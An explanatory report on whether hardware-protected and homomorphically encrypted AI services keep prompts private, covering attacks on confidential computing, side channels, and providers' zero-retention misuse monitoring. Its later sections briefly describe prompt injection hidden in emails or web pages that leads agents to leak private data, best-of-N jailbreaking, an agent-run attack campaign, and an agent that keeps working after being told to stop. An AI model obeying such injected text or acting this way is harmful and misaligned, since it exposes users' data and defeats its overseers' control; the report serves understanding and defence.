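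DDRop can also switch someone else's confidential virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the operator copy its memory in plaintext. Each attempt has a 50% chance of working, and the attacker can restore the original settings afterwards. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the switch to debug mode works only in TDX's default mode. An optional, stricter mode blocks it, but an attacker can still forge the measurement of a virtual machine they started themselves.

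### Why a stolen attestation key is worse than a leaked prompt

An attacker who steals an attestation key can harm more patients than one who reads a single patient's question in memory, because the thief can impersonate a protected server for as long as phones accept the key. The WireTap researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that an attacker can then "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running the code unprotected.

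A thief with such a key can fake a report from an ordinary computer with no protection. When the patient's phone sends a fresh random number, the thief writes a report containing that number, the expected measurement, a recent patch level and a public key whose private half the thief holds. The thief signs it with the stolen key, and the signature leads back to Intel's certificate. The report passes every check the phone makes, and the phone encrypts the biopsy question with the thief's public key, so the thief can read it.

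The thief also has to get the phone to connect to the false server. That is difficult for a stranger but easy for a dishonest provider, because it controls the load balancers that route each request.

Chuang and colleagues took their key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, so a stricter patch requirement wouldn't have excluded it. They then ran AI workloads without any protection and also passed Nvidia's attestation, by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer as their own. The applications they fooled used dstack, the component that NEAR AI, Phala and Venice also rely on.

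Intel can revoke a stolen key's certificate, but only if someone reports the theft, and a thief who uses the key sparingly might never be noticed. Apple's requirement for evidence from two manufacturers and its public list of approved machines would both help.

### Why chip makers exclude physical attacks

Intel confirms in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the method works on its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6, but says such attacks remain out of scope. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it "does not plan to provide mitigations". It had given a similar answer in its notice on *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, when researchers reported an earlier memory attack that needed access to the motherboard.

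Chipmakers have practical reasons for using weaker encryption. Intel's first SGX processors, made for personal computers, could detect when old data had been put back into memory, and encrypting the same data again gave a different result. But this protection covered only a small amount of memory. Chuang and colleagues write that Intel gave it up to raise the limit from 512 megabytes to a terabyte, which servers need. Large AI models could not run on the older design.

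Other devices do resist physical attack. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, describes an IBM module from the 1990s that erased its keys if someone opened or drilled into its case. Such modules are small and sealed, but technicians have to open AI servers to replace failed parts.

Intel and AMD therefore leave physical security to whoever runs the data centre. This makes sense for a bank that rents servers from Google or Microsoft and mainly fears hackers. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that machines in tightly guarded data centres resist these attacks better, since someone has to get inside to install the interposer. A stranger would have to pass guards, cameras and locked cages.

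But the operator employs the data centre's guards, so they don't protect users from the operator. Meta wants to assure WhatsApp users that even Meta can't read the messages its servers process, and Apple makes a similar claim about Google's data centres. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* calls physical access "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Intel's and AMD's documents exclude physical access from their threat models, but many of their customers' privacy claims depend on protection against it.

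After TEE.fail, some services began checking that a processor is in a recognised cloud operator's building, or accepting only individual processors on an approved list. Either check would stop someone who buys a server, extracts its key at home and offers the machine to the public, but not a recognised operator who installs an interposer in its own building.

Better memory encryption is the real remedy, but it needs new chips. Intel has indicated that it can't change the encryption on existing processors through an update. Intel and AMD fixed an earlier attack, BadRAM, with updates in 2024, but researchers at KU Leuven designed Battering RAM to get around those fixes.

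### Attacks that need only software

An intruder who can't enter the building may still break in over the network and take control of the hypervisor. Confidential computing is supposed to withstand this kind of attack, and the hardware makers accept responsibility for many of the flaws that let it succeed.

*Mior* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP. A security processor on the AMD chip sets up the table that records which virtual machine owns each part of memory. The attack redirects that processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. The processor's checks pass, but it never sets up the real table. A malicious hypervisor can then read and change protected memory or forge attestation reports, without physical access to the server.

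*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a compromise that may be harder to repair, in which software alone was enough to extract a root secret from EPYC Milan, an older generation of AMD processors. The processor derives its attestation signing keys from this secret, so an attacker who has it can impersonate the chip. AMD can block this method of extraction, but an update can't replace a secret built into the chip.

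Some attacks extract secrets without disabling the protections. In Heracles, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2025) had the hypervisor move encrypted data in memory, which AMD's design permits. The processor re-encrypts the data each time, and comparing the results eventually revealed encryption keys and user passwords. *SKYFALL* recovers data that a confidential virtual machine has left in the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. AMD has assigned that flaw the identifier CVE-2026-40671.

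Intel's software has had serious flaws too. In a planned joint review of TDX, Intel and Microsoft confirmed six vulnerabilities. Three of them let an attacker defeat TDX's main purpose, keeping virtual machines private and intact, by forging attestation or taking over TDX's own control software. The result suggests that code this complex will have more flaws.

### Mistakes in building the service

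A company can also undermine sound hardware by setting it up badly. The best-documented example is WhatsApp's Private Processing, because Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to audit it before launch and let the firm publish the results. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, released in April 2026, lists 28 issues, including eight high-severity ones that could have let an attacker get around the privacy guarantees.

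One of these arose because the server loaded some settings after the processor had taken its measurement. A dishonest employee at Meta could have added a setting that made the system load an extra program, such as one that copied every message to another server. The phone would still have received a valid report with the expected measurement. Meta now limits the characters these settings can contain and rejects dangerous settings.

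Another fault was in how WhatsApp checked that a server's firmware was recent enough. It relied on the patch level that the firmware itself reported, so an attacker who had already taken over the firmware could make it report a newer one. WhatsApp now reads the patch level from a certificate that AMD has signed. That should work well on most processors, but probably not on a Milan chip whose root secret an attacker has stolen, because the attacker could derive the key for a newer patch level.

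The auditors also found that the server's report didn't include a fresh random number from the phone. An attacker who broke into a server once could therefore have used its report and the stolen keys to impersonate it indefinitely from anywhere. Meta now ties each report to a single connection.

By launch, Meta had fully fixed 16 issues and partly fixed four. It left the other eight, all minor, unfixed and explained why in the published report. Trail of Bits concluded that the issues were errors in building the system, not fundamental flaws in the technology, and that other companies would probably make the same ones. It also noted that outsiders still couldn't fully reproduce the software from its source code.

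*Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* describes related gaps that Bednar found at Venice in August 2026. The protected gateway that decrypts users' prompts assembled some of its code each time it started, so the measurement didn't identify the exact program. An administrator might also have been able to add a remote-login key, which the attestation wouldn't have shown. Bednar still considered the attestation more evidence than an ordinary provider's promise not to log.

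The audit left some questions about WhatsApp open. In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reported research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on the protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. The researchers found that an attacker could let a phone verify a genuine server and then divert the connection to a compromised one. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. They named Meta's system among those affected.

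According to SC Media, the cause is that the protocol checks which software a server is running but not which server it is. A list of approved machines would therefore help against both diversion and stolen keys. Meta has begun publishing the identities of its authorised servers in an outside log.

### What leaks without breaking the encryption

A side channel reveals information through something other than the content, such as its size or timing. The most obvious one in a chatbot comes from answers appearing a word or so at a time. The server often sends each token in its own encrypted packet as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the letters but not how many there are. If an answer begins "Atypical cells are", someone watching the network might see pieces of 8, 6 and 4 characters, counting the spaces.

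In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University trained a language model to guess sentences from sequences of token lengths. It accurately reconstructed 29% of an AI assistant's answers and identified the topic of 55%. OpenAI and Cloudflare responded by adding padding, meaningless extra characters that disguise the length of each token.

Grouping tokens together also hides their individual lengths, but packet sizes and timing can still reveal a conversation's topic. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft used them to pick out conversations about one sensitive topic, money laundering, across 28 models. For many of the models, their classifier scored above 98% on a measure that combines how many of the target conversations it finds with how many of the conversations it flags are correct matches.

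A more realistic test had 10,000 other conversations for each one on the topic. For many models, the classifier could still find 5% to 20% of the target conversations without raising a false alarm. If a government watched a million conversations and 100 were about money laundering, it could identify between 5 and 20 of those users without wrongly accusing anyone, assuming the test results carried over. It could do the same for another topic it could train the classifier on, such as abortion or a protest.

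The attacker only needs to watch the user's connection, which an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network can do. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral responded by adding random text of varying length to each part of a streamed answer. Microsoft judged that this removed the practical risk on its own service. But McDonald and Bar Or found that random padding, grouping tokens and injecting false packets each made the attack less accurate without fully preventing it. Sending the whole answer at once, padded to a standard size, would hide much more, but the user would have to wait for it.

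Trusted hardware doesn't prevent this because it doesn't change the pattern of packets leaving the machine. A relay makes that pattern less useful to an observer on the provider's side by hiding who is asking, but an observer on the patient's own network already knows whose connection it is.

TDXRay, a 2026 attack on Intel's TDX, used a more precise side channel inside the server to reconstruct people's prompts word for word, according to Unmitigated Risk. It targeted the step in which the CPU splits the text into tokens by looking up pieces of it in a large table. The host can observe which parts of the table the CPU reads. If "biopsy" is in one part and "recipe" in another, the host can tell which word was in the prompt without decrypting anything.

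This attack is especially worrying for AI services because it requires control of the host but no equipment. AMD reviewed the research for effects on its own chips and said in its notice on *TDXRay* that the techniques were already known, documented and out of scope. Chip makers generally expect programmers to write software that doesn't reveal secrets through its memory use. Cryptographers do this routinely, but few tokenizer developers would have thought they needed to.

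### A curious employee, a remote intruder and an operator with the machine

The hardware protects well against a curious employee. To read a conversation, an engineer would have to exploit a flaw in the processor, find an unmeasured setting as Trail of Bits did, or install an interposer and take over the host. Most curious employees wouldn't try, and few would know how. A technician with access to the racks is a greater danger, but wouldn't necessarily control the server's software, and a company can give rack access and software control to different people.

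A remote intruder has a better chance, mostly because of bugs. Attacks such as *Mior* let someone who has taken over the host read protected memory, and the NEAR AI breach showed that a bug in the protected software can make even such an attack unnecessary. Installing updates promptly helps a great deal, provided that phones actually refuse servers without them. An intruder who can only watch the network may learn a topic from the packets, but not the contents of the biopsy report.

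The hardware offers much less protection against a provider, cloud operator or state that has the machine and is determined to read its contents. The operator already controls the host software and has time to install a $159 device. The chip makers say they don't protect against such attacks, and current processors can't be fixed. De Meulemeester and colleagues list legally compelled government access among the ways an attacker could reach a server, and KU Leuven warns that Battering RAM can leave no trace.

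If the server really erased a question after answering it, an operator who installs an interposer the next day can't recover it. A stolen attestation key doesn't decrypt old messages either, so the operator has to decide to attack before the patient asks the question.

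## Does verifiable privacy remove the need for trust or only move it?

Attacks on the hardware support the broader objection that services such as Apple's and Meta's mostly change whom users must trust, rather than removing the need for trust. Portnoy and Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, question whether trusted execution environments on a company's servers solve the problem that AI features create for private messaging.

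Daniel Kahn Gillmor sets out the objection at length in an ACLU (American Civil Liberties Union) article about Meta's Private Processing. Hackers, governments, commercial pressure or the whims of its owner could turn Meta against its users. Gillmor argues that if people could rely on Meta to protect their messages whatever happened, they wouldn't need cryptography. Private Processing therefore has to protect messages even from Meta.

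Gillmor thinks verifiable privacy wouldn't remove the need for trust, because the phone has to accept so much without proof. AMD and Nvidia vouch for Meta's servers, and the phone's check is worthless if someone coerces or tricks either company into giving up its signing keys, or if either company's hardware has a flaw. Hardly any WhatsApp users will read the server's code. Meta offers researchers compiled programs but the source code for only some components, and a language model is hard to audit even with full access. Expert review is expensive, and Gillmor asks who will pay for it. Users who want to compare their phone's attestations with outside records have to create a report first, which few will do.

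Apple's original design raised a similar problem. *PCC*, a 2024 review by the security firm Trail of Bits, called the design excellent but warned that attestation would give users only limited guarantees because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". When an iPhone checks a server with an Apple chip, it relies on Apple's own assurance about that server.

### The app that does the checking

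The company that runs the service often also writes the app that checks it. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) includes a section on "client trust anchors", the keys or certificates that an app accepts without further proof. Because Meta writes WhatsApp, it decides which keys or certificates the app accepts this way.

A dishonest provider could therefore release an app that copies the patient's biopsy question before encrypting it, and its unchanged servers would still pass every check. Homomorphic encryption has the same weakness.

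Such an app would be risky to release to everyone because researchers can download it and take it apart, which they can't do with a provider's server. A special version sent to one person would be much harder to notice. Websites make this kind of targeting easier because they can send different code on each visit.

An independent app helps because the provider doesn't control its code. Brave, for example, writes the browser that checks NEAR AI's servers, so NEAR AI can't weaken the check by itself, though the patient still has to trust Brave.

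### Thompson's compiler

Reading all the source code wouldn't completely settle the matter either. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, explained why in his 1984 Turing Award lecture.

A compiler is a program that turns source code into working programs, and programmers usually build a new version of a compiler with an older one. Thompson described altering a compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would open any account. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have seen this change, so he added a second one that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a clean copy of its own source. Thompson could then delete the suspicious lines. Every new login program still accepted the secret password, even though there was no trace of it in the source code of the compiler or the login program.

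"You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself," Thompson concluded. He warned that a bug planted in microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor, would be almost impossible to detect.

The same trick could defeat a reproducible build. If a hundred researchers compile a private AI service's code with the same poisoned compiler, they will all get the same poisoned program, and its measurement will match the one in the chip's report.

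David A. Wheeler developed a test for this, described most fully in his 2009 dissertation. A researcher compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the resulting program to compile the same source. If the suspect compiler contains no hidden trick, the final program should match, bit for bit, the one that compiler makes from its own source. A trick would make the two programs differ unless the unrelated compiler contained it too. The researcher still has to trust something, but an attacker would now have to corrupt two compilers instead of one.

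### When the model passes the question on

A model can also reveal a user's question even when all the protections work. In *The future of Siri* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green writes that Apple's expanded system is probably good enough to keep Apple and Google from reading users' data. He worries more about what an AI agent with internet access will do with the data.

Suppose the user asks an agent to arrange a business dinner for six. The agent reads the user's messages and learns that one guest, Mike, is allergic to Szechuan peppercorns and is having an affair. To find a restaurant, it has to ask a search engine or an ordinary chatbot, and it might send thirty facts about the guests at once to be efficient. This could leak private details even though nobody had broken into the protected machine. Similarly, an assistant that looks up nearby specialists for the patient could reveal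 the suspected diagnosis to the search company.

Strangers can make this worse by hiding instructions for the agent in an email or web page. Green cites Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and the ability to send messages out. An attacker may be able to trick an agent with all three into sending them the private data.

Attestation can't prevent this. An auditor can check the code that connects the model to a search tool, but can't tell from a measurement what the model will search for. A provider could let the user approve each search or turn searching off. Green mentions that OpenAI introduced a "lockdown mode" that stops ChatGPT from searching the web, because it might upload sensitive documents. These restrictions make the assistant less useful.

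### Who could read a prompt alone

The table shows who could read the patient's question without help and with little chance of discovery. It assumes that the provider, cloud operator and chip maker are separate companies. For the homomorphic service, it assumes that only the user has the key, which isn't yet true of Bel-0's public preview.

| Party | Ordinary service | Hardware-protected service | Homomorphic service |
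|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's administrator | Yes | Only by exploiting a flaw or an unmeasured setting | No |
| Cloud operator with physical access | Yes | Yes, on processors with known weaknesses | No |
| Maker of the server's chips | Only through a flaw planted in the chips | Through a planted flaw; with its signing keys, only if someone diverts the question to a false server | No |
| Author of the server software | Yes | Yes, until a reviewer finds the code | No |
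| Author of the app | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maker of the phone's operating system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Search engine or other outside tool | Whatever the model sends | Whatever the model sends | Whatever the user's device sends |

Homomorphic encryption excludes everyone on the server's side, but the app and the phone remain a risk in all three cases.

### Whether moving trust can reduce it

Gillmor is right that hardware doesn't eliminate trust, but moving trust can still make users safer. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* explains that trusted execution environments "decouple who runs the chip" from who secures it. AMD secures the chip and never receives the patient's question. The cloud operator does receive it but can't sign a report in AMD's name.

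This separation can reduce the risk of exposure. Suppose four parties could each expose the question alone, and each has an independent 5% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. If exposure instead requires two parties to act together, and each has an independent 5% chance of going wrong, the risk is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%.

The 5% is invented, because nobody knows the real figure. An ordinary service has far more than four parties who could read a prompt, and with 20, the same calculation gives a risk of about 64%. Cutting the number from 20 to four would lower the risk by more than two-thirds, though users would still have to trust those four.

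Some attacks on real hardware-protected services require compromising several parties, while others require only one. A thief with one manufacturer's signing key also needs a way to divert the patient's question, and on Apple's Google Cloud servers would need to forge another manufacturer's evidence as well. But the app's author can act alone, and so can a cloud operator with an interposer. If each of those two independently has a 5% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is 9.75%. Requiring more parties for other attacks doesn't reduce that risk. Designers would therefore gain most by removing the parties who can act alone.

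The 0.25% figure also depends on the two parties failing independently. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a single event that compromises both, such as a government order or a break-in at a shared head office. The risk that both fail is then at least 1%, four times the original estimate. If both parties are departments of one company, with the same managers and the same reasons to cheat, the risk could be close to 5%.

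For this reason, Apple's original system looks weaker than a list of its safeguards suggests. Apple designed the phone and the server's chip, wrote the software on both, and ran the data centre. Moving some of the work to Google's data centres brought in Google, Intel and Nvidia. This could make Apple's claim easier to believe, because some kinds of cheating would now require another company's help. But Apple still writes the software that handles the user's question on both the phone and the server.

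Meta buys its chips from AMD and Nvidia, but runs the servers and writes the server software and WhatsApp. All three companies are American, so one government could pressure several of them at once.

### Whether cryptography is different

Green says the purpose of cryptography is to replace "I promise not to look" with "I can't." Homomorphic encryption comes closer to this than trusted hardware does. In *AI Assistants*, de Alfaro, Fábrega and colleagues argue that homomorphic encryption provides the same confidentiality as end-to-end encryption, while trusted hardware provides a different guarantee and can't be a substitute. Encryption depends on mathematical assumptions and sound software, while trusted hardware depends on how chips are designed and manufactured. Knodel adds in conference slides that encryption also needs a trustworthy supply chain, though a different one.

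Trusting a cryptographic assumption is different from trusting a chip maker. The assumption is that some calculation is too hard for anyone, including the provider, the chip maker and the government. No employee has a master key that a criminal could buy. The methods are public, so anyone can try to break them, whereas chip makers keep much of their designs secret.

But mathematical assumptions can turn out to be wrong. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had independently found mathematical flaws in some of the cryptography now used online. The flaws "have always existed", so people had been relying on weaker protection than they thought. The companies say that the public faces no immediate threat and that the findings don't affect the post-quantum standards, which the US standards agency NIST chose to withstand future quantum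 computers. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by mid-2027.

The statement doesn't name any algorithms, so it isn't evidence against any particular scheme, including the one Bel-0 uses. It also doesn't establish how far such discoveries will go. About a week earlier, Moxie Marlinspike had said that nobody knows whether AI can break encryption, according to *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* (Constantin, 2026).

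Some people may confuse this with another announcement from the same week, which *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, 2026) treats separately. That announcement concerned lattices, the mathematical structures behind several of NIST's post-quantum standards. It is also relevant to homomorphic encryption, much of which relies on a lattice problem called learning with errors, as *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE* (Smart) explains. In this problem, an attacker has to find a secret from many equations that each contain a small random error.

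Anthropic found a way for a quantum computer to attack some structured versions of this problem. As the problem gets larger, the work required grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. If an attack takes 2ⁿ steps, doubling *n* from 64 to 128 raises the work from 2⁶⁴ to 2¹²⁸. If it takes *n* to the power log₂ *n* steps, a simple example of the slower kind of growth, the same doubling raises the work only from 2³⁶ to 2⁴⁹.

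CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by a group of cryptographers, found that the new attack is far from practical. The attack needs vastly more computation against NIST's lattice standards than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves impractical. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concludes that the results don't break lattice-based cryptography. But homomorphic systems use different settings from NIST's standards, so CIRG's comparison doesn't automatically apply to them.

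HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard, is a clearer example of an assumption weakening. *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (The Quantum Insider, July 2026) reported that the model Claude Mythos Preview had found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited before. The discovery halved HAWK's security margin while NIST was still evaluating it. Anthropic and OpenAI write that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them", so a successful attack like this one weakens the case for trusting HAWK.

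A broken cipher can do more lasting damage than a broken chip. Someone who records the patient's encrypted question today can read it if the encryption fails in ten years, whereas a chip flaw discovered then won't expose a question the server erased after answering.

A broken cipher would also endanger hardware-protected services, because the phone encrypts the question before sending it to the protected machine, and the chip's signed report relies on cryptography. These services therefore depend on both their chips and their cryptography. A homomorphic service still depends on its cryptography, but it doesn't rely on the server's chips for secrecy, so it has fewer ways to fail.

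### Running the model at home

Users can avoid most of these problems by not sending the question to a server. In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, Gillmor (writing as dkg) calls local computing the "baseline step" for people who want AI in their chats. Portnoy and Klosowski consider AI that runs entirely on the device "less concerning", and de Alfaro and colleagues recommend it whenever possible.

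A local model leaves no provider or cloud operator to trust and makes attestation unnecessary. The patient can check that the model runs locally by turning off the internet connection and seeing whether it still answers. A dishonest program could save the conversation and send it later, so a very cautious person would keep the machine offline.

The patient would still have to trust the device. A home computer full of malware could easily be less private than one of Apple's servers. The ACLU has published a warning from Signal's Meredith Whittaker that if Apple or Google built a networked AI agent into a phone's operating system, no messaging app could keep chats private. In November 2026, Signal updated its phone apps to limit AI agents' access to private chats. Klosowski (2026), in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, calls the update "a useful new barrier".

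Memory limits which models people can run on their own machines. An eight-billion-weight model compressed to half a byte per weight takes up about 4 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The 397-billion-weight model that Nvidia used in its speed tests would need about 200 GB at the same compression, far more than most people have. A hospital could buy a large enough server, but its own administrators would be able to read the prompts.

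Bel-0 uses homomorphic encryption and needs eight data-centre GPUs to run a model that the patient could run on a laptop, without trusting a new encryption system or waiting five minutes for an answer. Bel-1's 27 billion weights would take up about 13.5 GB, which a good laptop could also handle. For now, homomorphic services mainly suit people whose devices can't run even these models. The case for them will be much stronger if they can run models too large for a laptop.

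### Whether "end-to-end encrypted" is a fair label

Companies and journalists often describe hardware-protected services as end-to-end encrypted. According to Beebom's *WhatsApp Private Processing*, Meta uses the term for the connection between the phone and its protected servers, because only the phone and those servers have the key. 9to5Mac's *WhatsApp borrowing Apple’s Private Cloud Compute approach to AI privacy* applies the term to Apple's system. But Apple had written that complete end-to-end encryption was not an option, because the server needs access to the data in the request.

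There is a reasonable case for the label. The machines between the phone and the protected server handle only ciphertext, as they do with Signal. Cross-Border Data Forum calls Meta's Incognito Chat "the closest functional equivalent" to the way WhatsApp protects messages between two people, and describes its protection as "architectural rather than contractual". A patient who writes to a chatbot also knows the message is going to one, so one could fairly call the server an end.

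People learned the term "end-to-end encrypted" from messaging apps, where each end is a device that belongs to someone in the conversation. Tech Policy Press' *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?* observes that people treat AI assistants as personal tools even though the assistants belong to corporations. With Incognito Chat, Meta owns the machine that decrypts the user's question. A user who hears the term would reasonably assume that nobody at Meta could read the chat by tampering with a server, but the hardware can't guarantee that.

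The label is especially misleading when an AI feature reads a group chat. Gillmor points out that WhatsApp's "Advanced Chat Privacy" setting stops everyone in the chat from using its messages for AI features, and takes this as an implicit admission that these features leak data. Meta may just want to let people keep AI out of their conversations, but the setting suggests that some users see the AI as an outsider. EFF argues that AI features must not make encrypted conversations less secure by leaking data automatically, and that users need an accessible way to turn off the AI's access.

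"Encrypted to protected hardware" would describe Meta's, Apple's and Brave's services more accurately than "end-to-end encrypted". A homomorphic service could fairly use the stronger term if the user alone had the key. Companies also have a legal reason to be careful. De Alfaro and colleagues note that American regulators have sued companies that advertised end-to-end encryption but didn't always encrypt the data.

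## Can a provider that cannot read prompts still stop misuse?

Encryption that keeps a provider from reading prompts hides a criminal's questions about breaking into a hospital as well as a patient's question about a biopsy. Providers normally catch such criminals through misuse monitoring, in which software or staff check prompts and answers for dangerous or prohibited use. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a way to continue this monitoring for business customers without letting their own staff read the conversations.

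### Why providers want to compare conversations

A provider can check each request separately without storing anything. A classifier examines the prompt and answer during processing and blocks them if they look dangerous, and then the server deletes both. Standard zero data retention works this way, but it can miss an attack split across several requests that each look harmless.

Suppose someone asks a model on Monday for a script that lists the computers on a network. On Tuesday they ask how a login service handles failed passwords, and on Wednesday how to compress a folder and send it to another server. IT staff ask for such things every day, but the three requests together could be preparation for data theft. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives a similar example of requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest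 an attempted cyberattack.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the comparison can add. Suppose the odds that an account belongs to an attacker are 1 to 10,000, and attackers make each kind of suspicious request three times as often as other people do. One such request raises the odds to 3 to 10,000, which is far too low to justify blocking anyone, and a filter that discards each request never gets past those odds. Eight requests considered together multiply the original odds by 3⁸, or 6,561, which makes the chance that the account belongs to an attacker about 40%. After ten, it is about 86%. Real requests aren't independent, so the true figures would rise more slowly.

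When Anthropic explained the 30-day retention rule it introduced in June, it gave several real examples of misuse that may become visible only across many requests. One is "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. Others are state espionage and data extortion campaigns. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds the theft of a business customer's login details. A thief who uses a hospital's account may send nothing that looks dangerous, but may use it very differently from the hospital's staff.

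OpenAI makes the same argument and extends it to AI agents. A filter that examines only an agent's latest step could miss that the agent has kept working after the user told it to stop.

### What outsiders can check

The best public evidence comes from Anthropic's threat intelligence report of September 2026. The report describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). An AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A filter that examined only one delegated task would have found little sign of the rest of the attack.

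This is good evidence that such attacks happen, but weaker evidence that Anthropic needs to keep every customer's conversations for 30 days. The company says it has seen "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse. It doesn't say in its announcement or its explanation of the rule how many attacks it caught only because it had stored the text, or why it chose 30 days instead of 10 or 60.

Anthropic's leadership received a "comprehensive internal report" on how new retention policies could improve the company's safeguards, according to an entry dated 2 April 2026 in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. Anthropic redacted the public roadmap and its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), partly to avoid helping attackers. That is a sensible reason, since a list of the patterns Anthropic looks for would show attackers what to avoid. But the redactions leave outsiders unable to judge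 how much the stored text helps.

OpenAI's agreement gives the argument some independent support. OpenAI told Axios that it needs some context over time, even though it was promoting zero data retention to customers who disliked Anthropic's rule and so had a commercial reason to say that checking single requests was enough.

Anthropic also made an exception in September, when it let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until its new system was ready. It evidently considered the risk from those customers acceptable for a few months, although a criminal could have stolen their login details too.

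### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September 2026. It had reached its first customers by 24 November, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026), and is now in public beta. For a hospital that turns on all of its protections, it works like this:

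1. The hospital's software sends Claude a prompt, and Claude answers as usual.
2. The prompt and answer go to the hospital's own cloud storage, where the hospital's key encrypts them. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic keeps no copy after the transfer.
3. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic. They look for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials.
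4. If the systems find a worrying pattern, they create a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or answers. The hospital's security team collects it from the storage or through an API.
5. The hospital's own staff read the conversations and decide what to do.

Many customers had asked for the last step because strict rules govern who may see the legally privileged documents or drug safety reports they handle. Their own reviewers already have the necessary training and clearance. But as Help Net Security points out, the customer now has to staff the alert queue. A clinic without the overnight staff of a large bank might not open a Safety Case until Monday.

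When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or the version Google manages on its cloud, Amazon or Google runs the safeguards, and the data stays in that company's environment.

The customer's storage, the customer's key and fully automated review are separate options, so a hospital has to turn on all three to get the whole arrangement. Anthropic charges nothing extra, but the hospital pays its cloud operator for the storage. According to Anthropic's documentation, the hospital also can't submit new batch jobs through the API or use the company's hosted agent service. On the most capable models, using the hospital's own key also turns off "structured outputs", which make answers fit a fixed format.

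### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed its system, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August 2026. Customers can keep conversations on their own infrastructure. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them on its servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. In both cases, automated systems examine related conversations together.

The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only its category and severity. OpenAI might learn, for example, that a hospital's account had triggered a high-severity alert for cyberattacks, but not what anyone had typed. It can use this to decide whether to restrict the account. If the hospital thinks the alert is wrong, it can send OpenAI the relevant conversations as part of an appeal. Otherwise OpenAI's staff don't see them, apart from images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material.

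Anthropic sends its alerts directly to the customer and has not made clear whether it also receives a signal. This could matter a great deal when the customer is the attacker.

CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at the consultancy Greyhound Research, on how Anthropic and OpenAI differed in August. He said Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wanted to keep the alert and leave the case with the customer. About a week later, Anthropic announced a system much closer to OpenAI's. Gogia also said that zero data retention moves the work of investigating incidents to the customer without reducing it.

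OpenAI promised to start a wider rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. It has since included a zero-retention safety system in the package it offers with its Private Inference pilot. But neither the white paper nor a notice of a general rollout had turned up by early December.

### What the customer's key protects

The hospital's key protects its stored conversations from a thief who copies the files and from an Anthropic employee who can't use the key. But software can't find a pattern in conversations it can't read, and as The Stack notes, customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. The hospital therefore has to give the monitoring software the plaintext, and while the software has access, the key doesn't protect the conversations from whoever controls it.

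An audit log helps only a little. Anthropic says its use of the customer's key appears in the cloud operator's logs, which would reveal a sudden jump in decryption. But if the software decrypts its usual 1,000 conversations and secretly copies one, the log looks normal. The hospital can withdraw the key, but that would also stop the monitoring, and Anthropic would presumably then end the hospital's access to its most capable models.

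Neither company's announcement offers customers a way to verify the monitoring software through attestation. Both systems are therefore technical restrictions that the provider controls and outsiders can't check. Gogia thinks the design is entirely workable and that verification is the hard part.

The systems still reduce the risk considerably. An intruder at Anthropic would no longer find a month of the hospital's conversations, and far fewer employees could open them. But the hospital should ask whether Anthropic's two-year retention of flagged conversations still applies, because the company's documentation doesn't clearly exempt customers of the new system.

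### Running the monitor inside protected hardware

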